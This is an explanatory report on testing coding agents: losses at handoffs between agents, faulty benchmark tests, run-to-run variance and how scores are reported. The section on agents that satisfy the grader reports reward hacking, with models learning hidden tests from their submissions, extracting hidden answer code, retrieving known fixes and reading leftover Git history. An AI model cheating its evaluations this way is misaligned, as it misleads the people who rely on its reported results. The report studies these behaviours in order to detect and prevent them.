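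*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur et al., 2026) measured how often a main agent left something out. In this benchmark, an agent has to build another AI agent for a simulated business user, such as one that checks contracts against company policy. In the researchers' own harness, an orchestrator interviews the user and plans the work, and a sub-agent writes the code. Each call to the sub-agent starts a new conversation, but files from earlier calls remain in the workspace.

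The finished program had to read attached documents from a field called `file_data`, a name given in the orchestrator's instructions. In one build, the orchestrator, Claude Opus 4.8, told the sub-agent only that the document text was "whatever is in the input". The sub-agent wrote code that looked for fields called `content`, `data` and `b64`, so the program never read the contract it was supposed to check.

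An exact field name is easy to search for, which let the researchers assign blame by a simple rule:

| Did the orchestrator have the name? | Did it pass the name on? | Cause of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| No | – | The orchestrator never obtained it |
| Yes | No | The handoff lost it |
| Yes | Yes | The sub-agent made a mistake |

They applied this rule to 292 builds by seven models and found that the handoff had lost the attachment field in 29 of them (9.9%). Only three of the seven tasks involve attachments, and those tasks made up 126 of the builds, so the loss rate among them was 23%. Contract review accounted for 24 of the 29 losses. The researchers point out that the specification for contract review, unlike the one for analysing customer calls, had no section on the interface.

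Another 25 builds failed a check of the field names in the program's response. In 19 of these, the orchestrator had never obtained the names. In the other six, the sub-agent had the names but still made a mistake. A tester who blamed the handoff for every mismatch between the two agents would have misdiagnosed all 25 failures.

Srivastava and colleagues describe the 9.9% as a lower bound. Their rule attributes the error to the sub-agent if the orchestrator passed on the name only after the sub-agent had written the code. The audit also can't detect lost information that has no exact name, such as a business rule or an answer from the user. A tester would need a judging model or a person to check whether a brief includes the migrations rule, because "Leave the schema as it is" means much the same as the rule but shares no keyword with it.

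Stronger models lost the name field less often. Out of 18 builds with attachments per model, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 lost it in none, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in four each, and GPT-OSS-120B in eight. On contract review, builds that lost the field scored 0.18 on average and the others 0.44, but this difference is partly because weaker models lost the field more often and would probably have scored lower anyway.

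Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did the same tasks in Claude Code or Codex, where none of their 54 builds failed to read attachments. In those tools, the agent that writes the code reads the interface from a file. The researchers plan to give their sub-agent such a file too. Project-wide rules could reach a sub-agent the same way, so they would no longer depend on the orchestrator including them.

The main agent can also lose details when it passes on a sub-agent's report. If the sub-agent reports that it finished the JSON export but couldn't run the tests, the main agent may tell the developer that everything works. A tester can compare the two messages and then check the export.

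A delegation test also needs a run in which one agent does the whole job. UK AISI warns that systems with several agents often do no better than a single agent, and it recommends starting with one. If the single agent builds the JSON export just as well, the handoff has only added a step where instructions can be lost.

### Taking over from the same point

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, studied takeovers of interrupted coding work. They use "handoff debt" for the extra effort a new agent spends working out what the previous one did. Their experiment holds the code constant and changes only what the new agent learns about its history:

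1. The model Qwen3.6-27B starts a task from SWE-bench Verified.
2. The evaluation harness saves the project at up to three points: after the first edit to the source code, after the first test or build result that follows an edit, and after the first edit that follows a failed check.
3. A new agent, the successor, receives a saved project, the original issue and one of four kinds of context.
4. When the successor finishes, the official SWE-bench tests decide whether it has solved the task.

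With files only, the successor gets no account of the earlier work. The raw trace contains every command, result and edit up to the interruption. Summary notes are Qwen's free-form account of that trace. Structured notes have fixed fields, such as the changed files, the last test command, remaining doubts and a recommended next action. A program fills in some fields from the logs, and Qwen writes the rest.

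The 75 tasks gave 181 interruption points. Every task had the first two kinds, but only 31 had an edit after a failed check. The successors were Qwen3.6-27B again, Gemma 4 31B and Devstral Small 2 24B. Each successor ran from every point with each of the four kinds of context, for a total of 181 × 4 × 3 = 2,172 runs.

The table gives the median number of events, which are model actions and tool results, and the share of tasks solved.

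| Context | Qwen: events | Qwen: solved | Gemma: events | Gemma: solved | Devstral: events | Devstral: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 99 | 46.4% | 49 | 42.5% | 175 | 34.3% |
| Raw trace | 41 | 52.5% | 21 | 49.2% | 73 | 49.2% |
| Summary notes | 53 | 51.4% | 33 | 44.2% | 123 | 43.6% |
| Structured notes | 55 | 50.8% | 39 | 43.6% | 125 | 44.8% |

Giving the successor any account of the earlier work, rather than only the files, made the takeover shorter. The median number of events fell by 20% to 59%, and the median number of prompt tokens by 42% to 63%. The raw trace made the first prompt about 12 times as long (a median of 87,000 characters, against 7,200 with files only), but it still saved tokens overall because the successor needed far fewer steps.

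Two further experiments also found savings. When Qwen repeated 40 of the takeovers three times each, context still reduced the median number of events by 43% to 59%. KC and Budathoki also tested all nine pairings of the three models, including each model taking over from itself. In every pairing, the raw trace led to fewer events than the files alone. However, the token counts leave out the tokens used to write the notes, so the true saving from notes is somewhat smaller.

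The evidence that context helps agents solve more tasks is weaker. Devstral gained 9 to 15 percentage points from every kind of context. Qwen and Gemma gained about 6 percentage points from the raw trace, while their gains from notes were smaller and could be due to chance. Even the 6-point gains would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for nine comparisons. The confidence intervals are also probably too narrow, because they treat the 181 observations as independent although they come from only 75 tasks.

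### Finished work that looks unfinished

In 61 of the 181 saved projects, the code already passed the official tests. The successor wasn't told this and only had to avoid breaking the code. Another 110 projects needed more work, and in the remaining 10 the first agent had broken an existing feature. The table shows the two large groups separately.

| Context | Unfinished: Qwen | Unfinished: Gemma | Unfinished: Devstral | Finished: Qwen | Finished: Gemma | Finished: Devstral |
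|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 23.6% | 17.3% | 13.6% | 88.5% | 95.1% | 77.0% |
| Raw trace | 27.3% | 23.6% | 24.5% | 93.4% | 96.7% | 95.1% |
| Summary notes | 28.2% | 15.5% | 16.4% | 91.8% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| Structured notes | 26.4% | 16.4% | 20.9% | 95.1% | 98.4% | 93.4% |

The overall scores therefore overstate how well the successors continued the work. When Qwen received only the files, it ended with 84 solved projects, but 54 of those were already correct when it took over. It completed 26 of the 110 unfinished projects.

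Summary notes raised Devstral's total from 62 solved projects to 79, and they seem to have helped mainly by stopping it from "fixing" code that already worked. Of the 17 extra successes, 13 were finished projects that Devstral left intact, and only three were unfinished projects that it completed. Avoiding such needless changes may also explain part of the saving in events, since a successor that recognises finished work can check it and stop.

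One field of the structured notes states whether the work still needs finishing, which would reveal the answer if it came from the hidden tests. KC and Budathoki say the notes use nothing from those tests. The scores are consistent with this, because successor agents preserved finished projects about equally often with structured notes and with free-form summaries.

Qwen failed one task from the testing library pytest when given structured notes, which didn't make clear whether the earlier checks had passed, but succeeded with the raw trace and with summary notes. Only the raw trace led to a solution in one task from the documentation tool Sphinx, and only the structured notes did in another. Each result comes from a single run, so some may be due to chance. Every successor also had instructions to verify the handed-over text, and agents without such instructions might trust bad notes more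 readily.

All three successors are small open models, and they completed fewer than a quarter of the unfinished projects when given only the files. A stronger agent might gain less from notes because it could reconstruct the earlier work more easily, or it might make better use of them.

### What the interruption costs

KC and Budathoki compare successors with one another, so their results don't show how much the interruption itself reduces performance. Measuring that requires runs in which the first agent continues. *ContinuityBench* takes tasks from existing benchmarks for customer service, everyday apps and command-line work. It runs each task without a break, then interrupts it at controlled points and resumes it from the same state. With GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, average success fell from 41.7% without interruption to 28.0% with it.

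In *ContinuityBench*, an agent resuming an interrupted task got no context, a structured summary, or the summary plus the full history of actions. The summary alone did better than the summary with the history in 11 of 18 combinations of benchmark, model and type of interruption. This is weak evidence that the shorter context is better, because even if the two were equally good, one of them would fairly often come out ahead in at least 11 of 18 comparisons by chance. But it counts against the assumption that more history always helps. The paper also reports that richer context sometimes steered the agent too strongly.

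In *Handoff Debt*, all three successors had their highest overall solved rate with the raw trace. The two results are compatible because the successors in *Handoff Debt* got either the trace or notes, never both, and worked on different tasks. The tester has to try both for a particular agent.

An agent's score on fresh tasks may not predict how well it takes over from another agent. *Recovery-Bench* (2025) starts agents from the environments and action histories of failed attempts. GPT-5 did relatively poorly on the benchmark's terminal tasks from a clean start but improved significantly when recovering from another agent's failure.

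### Equal length, different content

*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) compares two contexts for each receiving agent. Both have the same number of visible tokens, so a receiver can't do better with notes simply because they are longer. One context is the most recent part of the transcript, verbatim. The other, called structured state, is GPT-4.1's organised account of the facts, commitments, completed actions and remaining work. The benchmark, HSC-Bench, has 1,039 tasks in two tracks.

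The repository track contains 300 real issues. GPT-5 has already taken ten actions on each, and the receiver must name the files and lines relevant to the issue. The score, line-F1, penalises both missed lines and unnecessary ones:

line-F1 = 2 × correct lines / (lines named + lines in the reference answer)

In one task, GPT-5.4 named 44 lines, 41 of which were among the 55 in the reference answer. Its score was 2 × 41 / (44 + 55) = 0.83.

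The continuation track contains 739 synthetic tasks, and a program checks 8 to 17 criteria on each. In 205 tasks, the receiver must keep track of decisions in a conversation. In 386, it handles an order after another agent has worked on it. The other 148 concern unfinished coding work, but the receiver only writes a progress report without editing files or running tests, so a good score doesn't show that it could finish the code.

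The table gives the results for four of the six receivers. "Mean" is the average share of criteria met, and "full pass" is the share of tasks in which the receiver met every criterion.

| Receiver | Context | Line-F1 | Mean | Full pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Recent transcript | 0.075 | 89.7% | 44.7% |
| | Structured state | 0.229 | 92.8% | 52.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Recent transcript | 0.121 | 87.2% | 41.1% |
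| | Structured state | 0.263 | 91.1% | 50.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | Recent transcript | 0.147 | 78.0% | 30.7% |
| | Structured state | 0.261 | 85.8% | 42.9% |
| Kimi K2 | Recent transcript | 0.031 | 82.8% | 27.5% |
| | Structured state | 0.192 | 79.5% | 36.5% |

Structured state helped all six receivers find relevant code. The gains were largest in the 217 of the 300 tasks where the earlier agent had come across a relevant file whose name no longer appeared in the recent transcript. The recent transcript is a weak baseline for these tasks because it lacks the information the receiver needs.

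The best receiver depends on the track. Gemini nearly ties with Sonnet 5 for first place at finding code but is well behind GPT-5.4, the leader, at continuing work. A team that chose a receiver for its ability to find code might therefore choose a poor one for the rest of the job.

With structured state, Kimi K2's mean continuation score fell by 3.3 points, but it fully passed 67 more tasks. This can happen when some results become perfect and others get much worse. For example, an agent that meets nine of ten criteria on each of two tasks has a mean of 90% and no full passes. If it then meets all ten on one task and five on the other, its mean falls to 75% and its full-pass rate rises to 50%. Structured state raised Kimi's score on the conversation tasks by 6.1 points and lowered its score on the order tasks by 9.4.

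The gains in full passes depend heavily on the choice of criteria. When Li and colleagues repeated the calculation with an added check that a particular field of the report gave the correct order status, five of the six gains became losses. Kimi's went from +9.1 points to −5.3, and only GPT-5.4 still gained. For four of the five losses, the confidence interval includes zero, so the check doesn't establish that structured state is harmful. But it leaves little basis for saying that structured state makes fully correct work more common.

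The format of the account may matter too. GPT-5.4 averaged 92.8% with structured state and 87.3% with a prose summary. Some summaries were cut off to fit the length limit, and for the coding reports, GPT-4.1 had the names of the required fields only when it wrote the structured version. On tasks without either problem, structured state still led by 3 points. KC and Budathoki found no consistent difference between structured and free-form notes, so the evidence for fixed fields is stronger for reporting a state than for repairing code.

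Passing on the full history may be safer than passing on structured state when the history fits. All six receivers had higher continuation scores with the full history, on both measures.

### Repeating a completed action

If an agent has already changed a delivery address, the next agent should not change it again. Li and colleagues looked at 19 order tasks in which both the structured state and the recent transcript clearly recorded the completed change. The six receiving agents repeated the change in 2 of 114 runs when given the structured state, both on the same task, and in none when given the recent transcript.

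Repetition was also rare across all the order tasks, with 18 successful repeats in 2,316 runs with structured state and 12 with the recent transcript. Setting the same address twice does no harm, which is a reason to test with actions that do harm when repeated, such as charging a customer or emailing an invoice.

A receiving agent that correctly reports a completed action may still repeat it. With structured state, the share of order tasks in which the receiver correctly listed the completed action rose from 77.3% to 87.3%, but the share in which it stayed within the limit of one address change was almost unchanged (95.5% to 95.3%).

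### Telling a bad brief from a weak receiver

Suppose an agent takes over the invoice project to add JSON and edits a migration, which the developer had forbidden. As after compaction, the rule may be missing from the agent's context, or the agent may have ignored it. After a handoff, the first agent's code may also have made the edit hard to avoid. The tester can't tell these causes apart from one failed run, but can return to the same handoff point and change one thing at a time.

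| What changes in the replay | Likely cause if the result improves |
|---|---|
| The brief, with the missing rule added | The original brief |
| The receiver, with the brief unchanged | The original receiver's ability to work from that brief |
| The code, replaced with a correct version | The first agent's code |

The tester should first repeat the original combination several times, because the failure may have been due to chance. If the corrected brief helps, then before blaming the agent that wrote the original, the tester has to check, as in AppSci-Bench, whether that agent ever had the missing information.

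In *Handoff Debt*, Qwen completed 10 percentage points more of the 110 unfinished projects than Devstral did when given only the files. With the raw trace, the gap was less than 3 points, so Devstral was not much worse at finishing the work once it knew what had happened. Devstral completed only 16.4% with summary notes, compared with 24.5% with the trace, so the notes probably left out something it needed. Testing Devstral only with the notes would have made it look like a weak receiver. Qwen may also have had an advantage because the same model had begun the work.

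A receiver can fail even with an ideal brief. In HSC-Bench, GPT-5.4's full-pass rate was 57.9% when it was given the full history and 85.3% when it was given the expected final state directly. Most of the failures with the full history therefore came from errors in working out the current state. The 14.7% that still failed with the expected state weren't missing any information, so those failures must come from the receiver's mistakes or from faults in the tests.

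Another control is to let the first agent continue its own work. GPT-5, which produced the histories in HSC-Bench, fully passed 53.0% of the tasks when it continued from its own full history. GPT-5.4 did slightly better from the same history, so changing models doesn't necessarily lower performance if the new model gets the full history.

A replay is useful only if every run starts from the same state. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of recovery from errors, restores a saved copy of the environment for each run and checks it before the model acts, for example by comparing stored values or the output of known commands. The simulated user then responds to the new run instead of repeating recorded messages. Commands that use the network can still give different results between runs.

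A different receiver may be unable to start, because the service that runs the model can reject a restored history before the model produces anything. *SecondChance* counts such a run as a failure but reports it separately, so that readers don't mistake a technical incompatibility for poor model performance.

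## How far a score can be trusted: faulty tests, cheating and repeated runs

By the eighth user turn in UserSWE, GPT-6 Astra had resolved 59 of the 72 tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 55. Astra's four-task lead may mean that it is better at fixing bugs in conversation. The lead may also come from tests that rejected correct fixes, an agent that found an answer instead of working it out, luck, or differences between the machines that ran the trials.

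### Tests that fail correct code

A faulty test can produce a false failure, where correct code fails, or a false pass, where wrong or incomplete code passes. For example, a test gives a false failure if it rejects a correct date fix because the function isn't called `format_export_date`. A test that exports only one invoice, dated 1 March, gives a false pass to a patch that prints 1 March on every invoice.

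OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI selected the benchmark's 500 tasks in 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench. The audit covered 138 tasks that the o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults.

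| Fault | Share of the 138 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a detail the issue doesn't specify | 35.5% | Tests for the code checker pylint import a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions |
| Tests check behaviour the issue doesn't describe | 18.8% | An issue from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but the tests cover three that the developers fixed together |
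| Other faults | 5.1% | – |

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model kept failing them. Faulty tests are one reason a strong model fails, so they should be rarer among the other 362 tasks. The Decoder, a technology news site, missed this distinction and reported that at least 59.4% of the benchmark's tasks are flawed. The audit supports only the claim that at least 82 of the 500 tasks (16.4%) have a serious fault. The full number may be higher, especially if it includes false passes, which are more likely among the tasks that models usually solve.

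If no agent could pass those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. But OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had passed 31 tasks that look almost impossible to solve fairly. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only` that the issue doesn't mention. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes. A test that requires an unstated name favors a model that was trained on the fix. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of some tasks or their fixes from memory.

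OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. It later audited SWE-bench Pro too and described the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Codex-based agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 as broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and by their labels 249 were broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. The estimate may be low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged.

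The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little and let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents chose it in 4.1%. False passes are harder to find because they don't leave a failed run to investigate.

The best score on these public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the engineers' labels are right, about a quarter of the tasks have faults that could make a correct solution fail. An agent that passed all the other tasks but none of the faulty ones would score about 75%. Agents that scored higher must have passed some of the faulty tasks, perhaps because they guessed what the tests checked for, remembered the fix or looked it up.

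### Checking the tests

Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution, a known answer that passes all the graders, for every task. Shen and colleagues ran their reference solutions through every round of EvoCode-Bench. This check can expose missing software, tests whose results change between runs, and requirements that no program could meet.

Running the reference solution would not have exposed the pylint fault, however, because the developers' own patch contains `get_annotation` and passes. Finding that kind of fault takes a second correct solution, written by someone who has seen only the issue. Reviewers of EvoCode-Bench similarly asked, for each task, whether a competent solution that differs from the reference could still pass.

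A tester can look for false passes by running the tests on a deliberately incomplete fix and on the original project, which still has the bug. UserSWE runs its replacement tests on the original project, and six of the 62 tests it rejected had also passed there.

Reading traces helps testers find faults that nobody anticipated. Anthropic says that when a frontier model fails every one of many trials of a task, the task is usually broken. The trace can show whether the agent made a mistake or the grader rejected a valid answer. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, found one such fault in its own tests. The instructions for some tasks set a target score, but the grader required a higher one, so models that followed the instructions failed while those that ignored them did better. Testers should also read traces from some successful runs, since failed runs can't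 reveal a false pass.

### Agents that satisfy the grader without doing the task

Even a sound test can give a misleading result if the agent finds a way around it. METR (2026) calls it cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon of ten hours means the model completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person ten hours. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same agent harness. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

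The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

Counting the attempts that involved cheating as failures may underestimate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes assumes that it could have solved them all. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more.

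METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities. It adds that the prompts and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate depends on the test as well as the model. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a team deciding whether to give an agent real work, because the team needs the work done as requested. The team should also report the cheating rate separately, since an agent that fails honestly is safer to use than one that fakes a result.

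Another problem with benchmarks built from public bug fixes is that the answers are often online. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain), a study from the coding-tool company Cursor, reports that an auditing model judged 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful SWE-bench Pro runs to have retrieved the known fix. In a stricter environment, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor has a competing model, and some of the drop could come from losing legitimate web access, but the result shows why isolation and trace review matter.

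The first of three main defences against cheating is to keep the hidden tests, the developers' fix and the scoring records out of the agent's reach, as UserSWE does. Testers also need to remove traces of earlier trials, because Anthropic found that Claude sometimes gained an advantage by reading the Git history from them.

Hidden checks on new inputs catch solutions that fit only the known examples. For the date bug, a tester could export invoices from several time zones, including some dated just before and after midnight. A patch that always prints 1 March would fail. When the scoring tests also guide the simulated user's messages, as in UserSWE, a separate set of tests hidden until the end would show whether the fix works beyond the cases the user complained about.

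The third defence is to review traces for suspicious successes. After each UserSWE run, an auditing agent checks for 13 kinds of problem, such as invented test results or a fix copied from the project's later history. An attempt that the harness blocked is flagged, but it invalidates the score only if it changed the verdict. Wu and colleagues also read traces themselves and add rules for new problems, which takes about one working day per batch.

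### The same agent on another day

Even with sound tests and an agent that doesn't cheat, a second run rarely gives exactly the same score. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) analyzes 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified tasks, using three models and two agent harnesses. The score from a single attempt at each task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which run was picked. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove randomness from the model's choice of words. Small differences early in a run led agents to different solutions.

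Resetting the sandbox before each run doesn't stop scores from varying. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, repeated runs of one task started from an identical state and scored from 0 to 0.679.

An agent's average score can stay steady across repeated runs while its results on individual tasks vary. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the same coding agent five times on 32 combinations of scenario and user persona. The average quality score barely changed, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale. But the agent passed only 15 of the combinations in all five runs, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16.

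Two measures describe this difference. For one task, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each trial succeeds with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

An agent with a 75% chance of passing each trial has a 98% chance of passing at least one of three (pass@3 = 1 − 0.25³) and a 42% chance of passing all three (pass^3 = 0.75³). In *AgentLens*, the agent passed 31 of the 32 combinations (97%) at least once in five runs and 15 (47%) in all five.

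A high pass@k is useful to a developer who can run several attempts and recognise a correct one. Pass^k is more relevant for an agent that works unattended. EvoCode-Bench's MT@4 is closer to pass@k because it credits the best of four attempts.

Both formulas assume that the trials are independent and have the same chance of success. If three trials share a machine that runs out of memory, they may all fail together, and 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ will be too high. The formulas also apply to one task at a time. An agent that always solves three of four tasks and never solves the fourth also averages 75%, but its pass@3 and pass^3 are both 75%, since repeating a task never changes the result.

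The tester should therefore estimate both measures for each task and then average them. If a task has c successes in n trials, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n trials, the estimates are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

There are ten ways to choose three trials from five. If four of the five trials succeeded, all ten choices include at least one success, so the estimate of pass@3 is 100%. Only four of the choices consist entirely of successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 40%.

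### Whether a four-task lead means anything

The four agents with the best discounted scores in UserSWE resolved between 76.4% and 81.9% of the 72 tasks by the eighth user turn. A standard error shows how much such a percentage would typically vary if the agent ran once on each of another 72 tasks of the same kind. For a success rate p on n independent tasks, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 76.4% this gives √(0.764 × 0.236 / 72), or 5.0 percentage points, and at 81.9% it gives 4.5. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so each score is uncertain by roughly nine or ten points.

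The two agents worked on the same tasks, so it is better to compare them task by task. Some tasks are hard for every agent, and comparing only the totals treats that shared difficulty as extra uncertainty. In UserSWE, the average discounted score varied much more between tasks (standard deviation 0.283) than between agents (0.073).

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives the formula for comparing two agents on the same tasks. The standard error of their average score difference is s/√n, where n is the number of tasks and s is the standard deviation of the per-task differences. For tasks that an agent either passes or fails, Jarmak recommends McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks that one agent passes and the other fails. The test calculates the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven.

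Astra's lead of four tasks over Fable could come from many different splits. Here are two possibilities:

| Only Astra resolved | Only Fable resolved | Standard error of the difference | Chance of a split this uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tasks | 0 tasks | 2.7 points | 13% |
| 12 tasks | 8 tasks | 6.2 points | 50% |

Even the first row, the best possible case for Astra, misses the usual 5% significance threshold. So a four-task lead can't establish a difference between two agents at that threshold, whatever the individual task results are.

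Wu and colleagues compared all 55 pairs of agents on their 72 tasks, correcting for multiple comparisons. Only five pairs differed reliably in the share of tasks resolved by the end. Seventeen pairs differed reliably in the discounted score, because it also separates an agent that needs one user turn from one that needs five. The discounted score is therefore better for comparing agents if the number of turns matters to the user.

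Paired comparisons require both agents to start from the same state. Jarmak planned an experiment in which one agent would have received a modified copy of each project and the other the original, but she rejected the pairing even though the tasks had the same names. In tests with a simulated user, the conversations will diverge as the agents do different work, but the opening request, the available facts and the rules for the user can still match.

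Results within one task are usually not independent. Under EvoCode-Bench's stopping rule, an agent that fails round 2 of a 15-round task gets 14 zeros from a single mistake. For a score near 50%, treating the benchmark's 227 rounds as independent observations gives a standard error of 3.3 points. If every round in a task had the same result, there would be only 26 independent observations, one per task, and the standard error would be 9.8 points. The correct figure lies between these two. A simple way to account for this is to calculate one score per task and measure how much those scores vary.

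Running each of UserSWE's 72 tasks ten times would give 720 results, but they would still cover only 72 tasks. The repeats reduce the uncertainty about how the agent does on those tasks, but an evaluator needs more tasks to better estimate how it would do on others. Jarmak suggests at least three trials. In one of her comparisons, a configuration led by 0.054 after a single run, largely because of one task. With three runs of each configuration, the lead shrank to 0.0035 and the difference on that task disappeared.

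A team can estimate in advance whether a test has enough tasks. Suppose two agents get different results on a fifth of the tasks, and one's true success rate is five percentage points higher. With one trial per task, a standard approximation gives about 620 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance threshold. A test with 72 tasks can reliably detect only much larger differences.

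### Memory limits that change the score

Repeating a test on the same machines won't reveal an error that affects every run. When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on its own systems, its scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed that amount but killed any container that exceeded it, even briefly, while the leaderboard's system enforced the limit less strictly.

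Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) compared six resource settings on the benchmark, from strict limits at the recommended amount to no limits, using the same Claude model, harness and tasks. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

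| Change in resource limits | Container errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| From the recommended amount to three times that amount | Fell from 5.8% to 2.1% | No clear change |
| From three times the amount to no limits | Fell from 2.1% to 0.5% | Rose by almost 4 points |

Raising the memory limit to as much as three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes, and most of the agents that had crashed would have failed anyway. Raising it further let agents use methods that had previously been impossible. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing several large Python packages, and under a tight limit the container runs out of memory before they write any code. Other models write the necessary mathematics themselves and need much less memory. The limit can therefore determine which model looks better.

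Discarding the crashed trials would not have fixed this, because much of the gain didn't come from preventing crashes. From the middle setting to no limits, the success rate rose more than twice as much as the error rate fell.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Anthropic ran 227 tasks ten times each, and scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the memory. Its engineers also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, perhaps because the model service was slower when busy, but they haven't measured this. These experiments used single requests, and tests with several user turns may be more sensitive, since a crash in the second turn can ruin every later turn.

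Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit at which the system kills the container. The two should be close enough that agents score about the same at either level. For Terminal-Bench, a limit of three times the recommended amount was close enough. Anthropic also advises readers to be sceptical of score differences below three percentage points unless they know the agents ran with matching configurations.

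### What a report should state

A score is much easier to interpret when the report includes the following:

| Item | Details to give |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, settings and dates of the runs |
| Agent harness | Version, system prompt, tools and permissions |
| Sandbox | Container image, network access, time limit, guaranteed and maximum resources |
| Tasks and graders | Versions, known faults and any changes to the tests |
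| Simulated user | Model, instructions and the facts it may reveal |
| Trials | Number per task, how the score combines them, and a confidence interval |
| Cost | Average per task for the agent, with the cost of grading listed separately |
| Exclusions | Refusals, crashes and cheating, with the number of each and how they count |

Cost can matter more than a small difference in score. Claude Fable 5.1 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both resolved 76.4% of UserSWE's tasks by the eighth user turn, but Fable cost an average of 710.5 yuan per task, about 165 times DeepSeek's 4.3 yuan. Grading is also expensive. In the DeepSeek sessions, the median cost of the judging model alone was 72.3 yuan, many times the cost of the agent.

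Excluding tasks from a score can change a ranking. UserSWE counts Fable's refusals as unresolved tasks, which is reasonable for a developer who needs the work done. A researcher who wants to know how well Fable fixes bugs when it agrees to try would also need the score without refusals. Readers can calculate both scores if a report gives the number of refusals.

### A small regression suite and a slower capability suite

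A team that uses coding agents can't run hundreds of long sessions every time someone edits a system prompt. Anthropic distinguishes regression suites from capability suites. A regression suite checks whether the agent can still do what it did before, so its pass rate should be close to 100%. A capability suite contains tasks the agent often fails, so the team can see improvement.

The regression suite should be small and quick enough to run after every change to the model, prompt or agent harness. Anthropic says that 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures are a good start for a new test set. For the invoice project, the tasks might include the date bug, a JSON export in the same session, and a request that could lead the agent to wrongly edit a migration after compaction. Program-based graders are best here because they are fast and consistent.

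An agent sometimes fails by chance, even on tasks it almost always passes. If a suite has 30 independent tasks and the agent passes each one 98% of the time, it will pass all 30 in only 55% of runs (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55). The team would see a failure in the other 45% even if nothing had changed. Repeating each failed task and raising an alarm only if it fails again reduces false alarms to about 1% of runs, but it also makes real problems easier to miss. If a change lowers the success rate on one task to 50%, a single run has a 50% chance of detecting the drop, while the two-failure rule has only a 25% chance. For serious violations, such as editing a forbidden migration, someone should read the trace after the first failure.

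The capability suite can run less often, for example when a new model comes out or before a major harness change. Long sessions, simulated users, handoffs and several trials per task belong in this suite. Once the agent passes a task reliably, the team can move it to the regression suite and add a harder one. Without new tasks, the capability suite stops showing progress. Qodo, a company that makes code-review software, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because the company's single-request tests didn't show the model's gains on longer work. It had to build new agent tests to see them.
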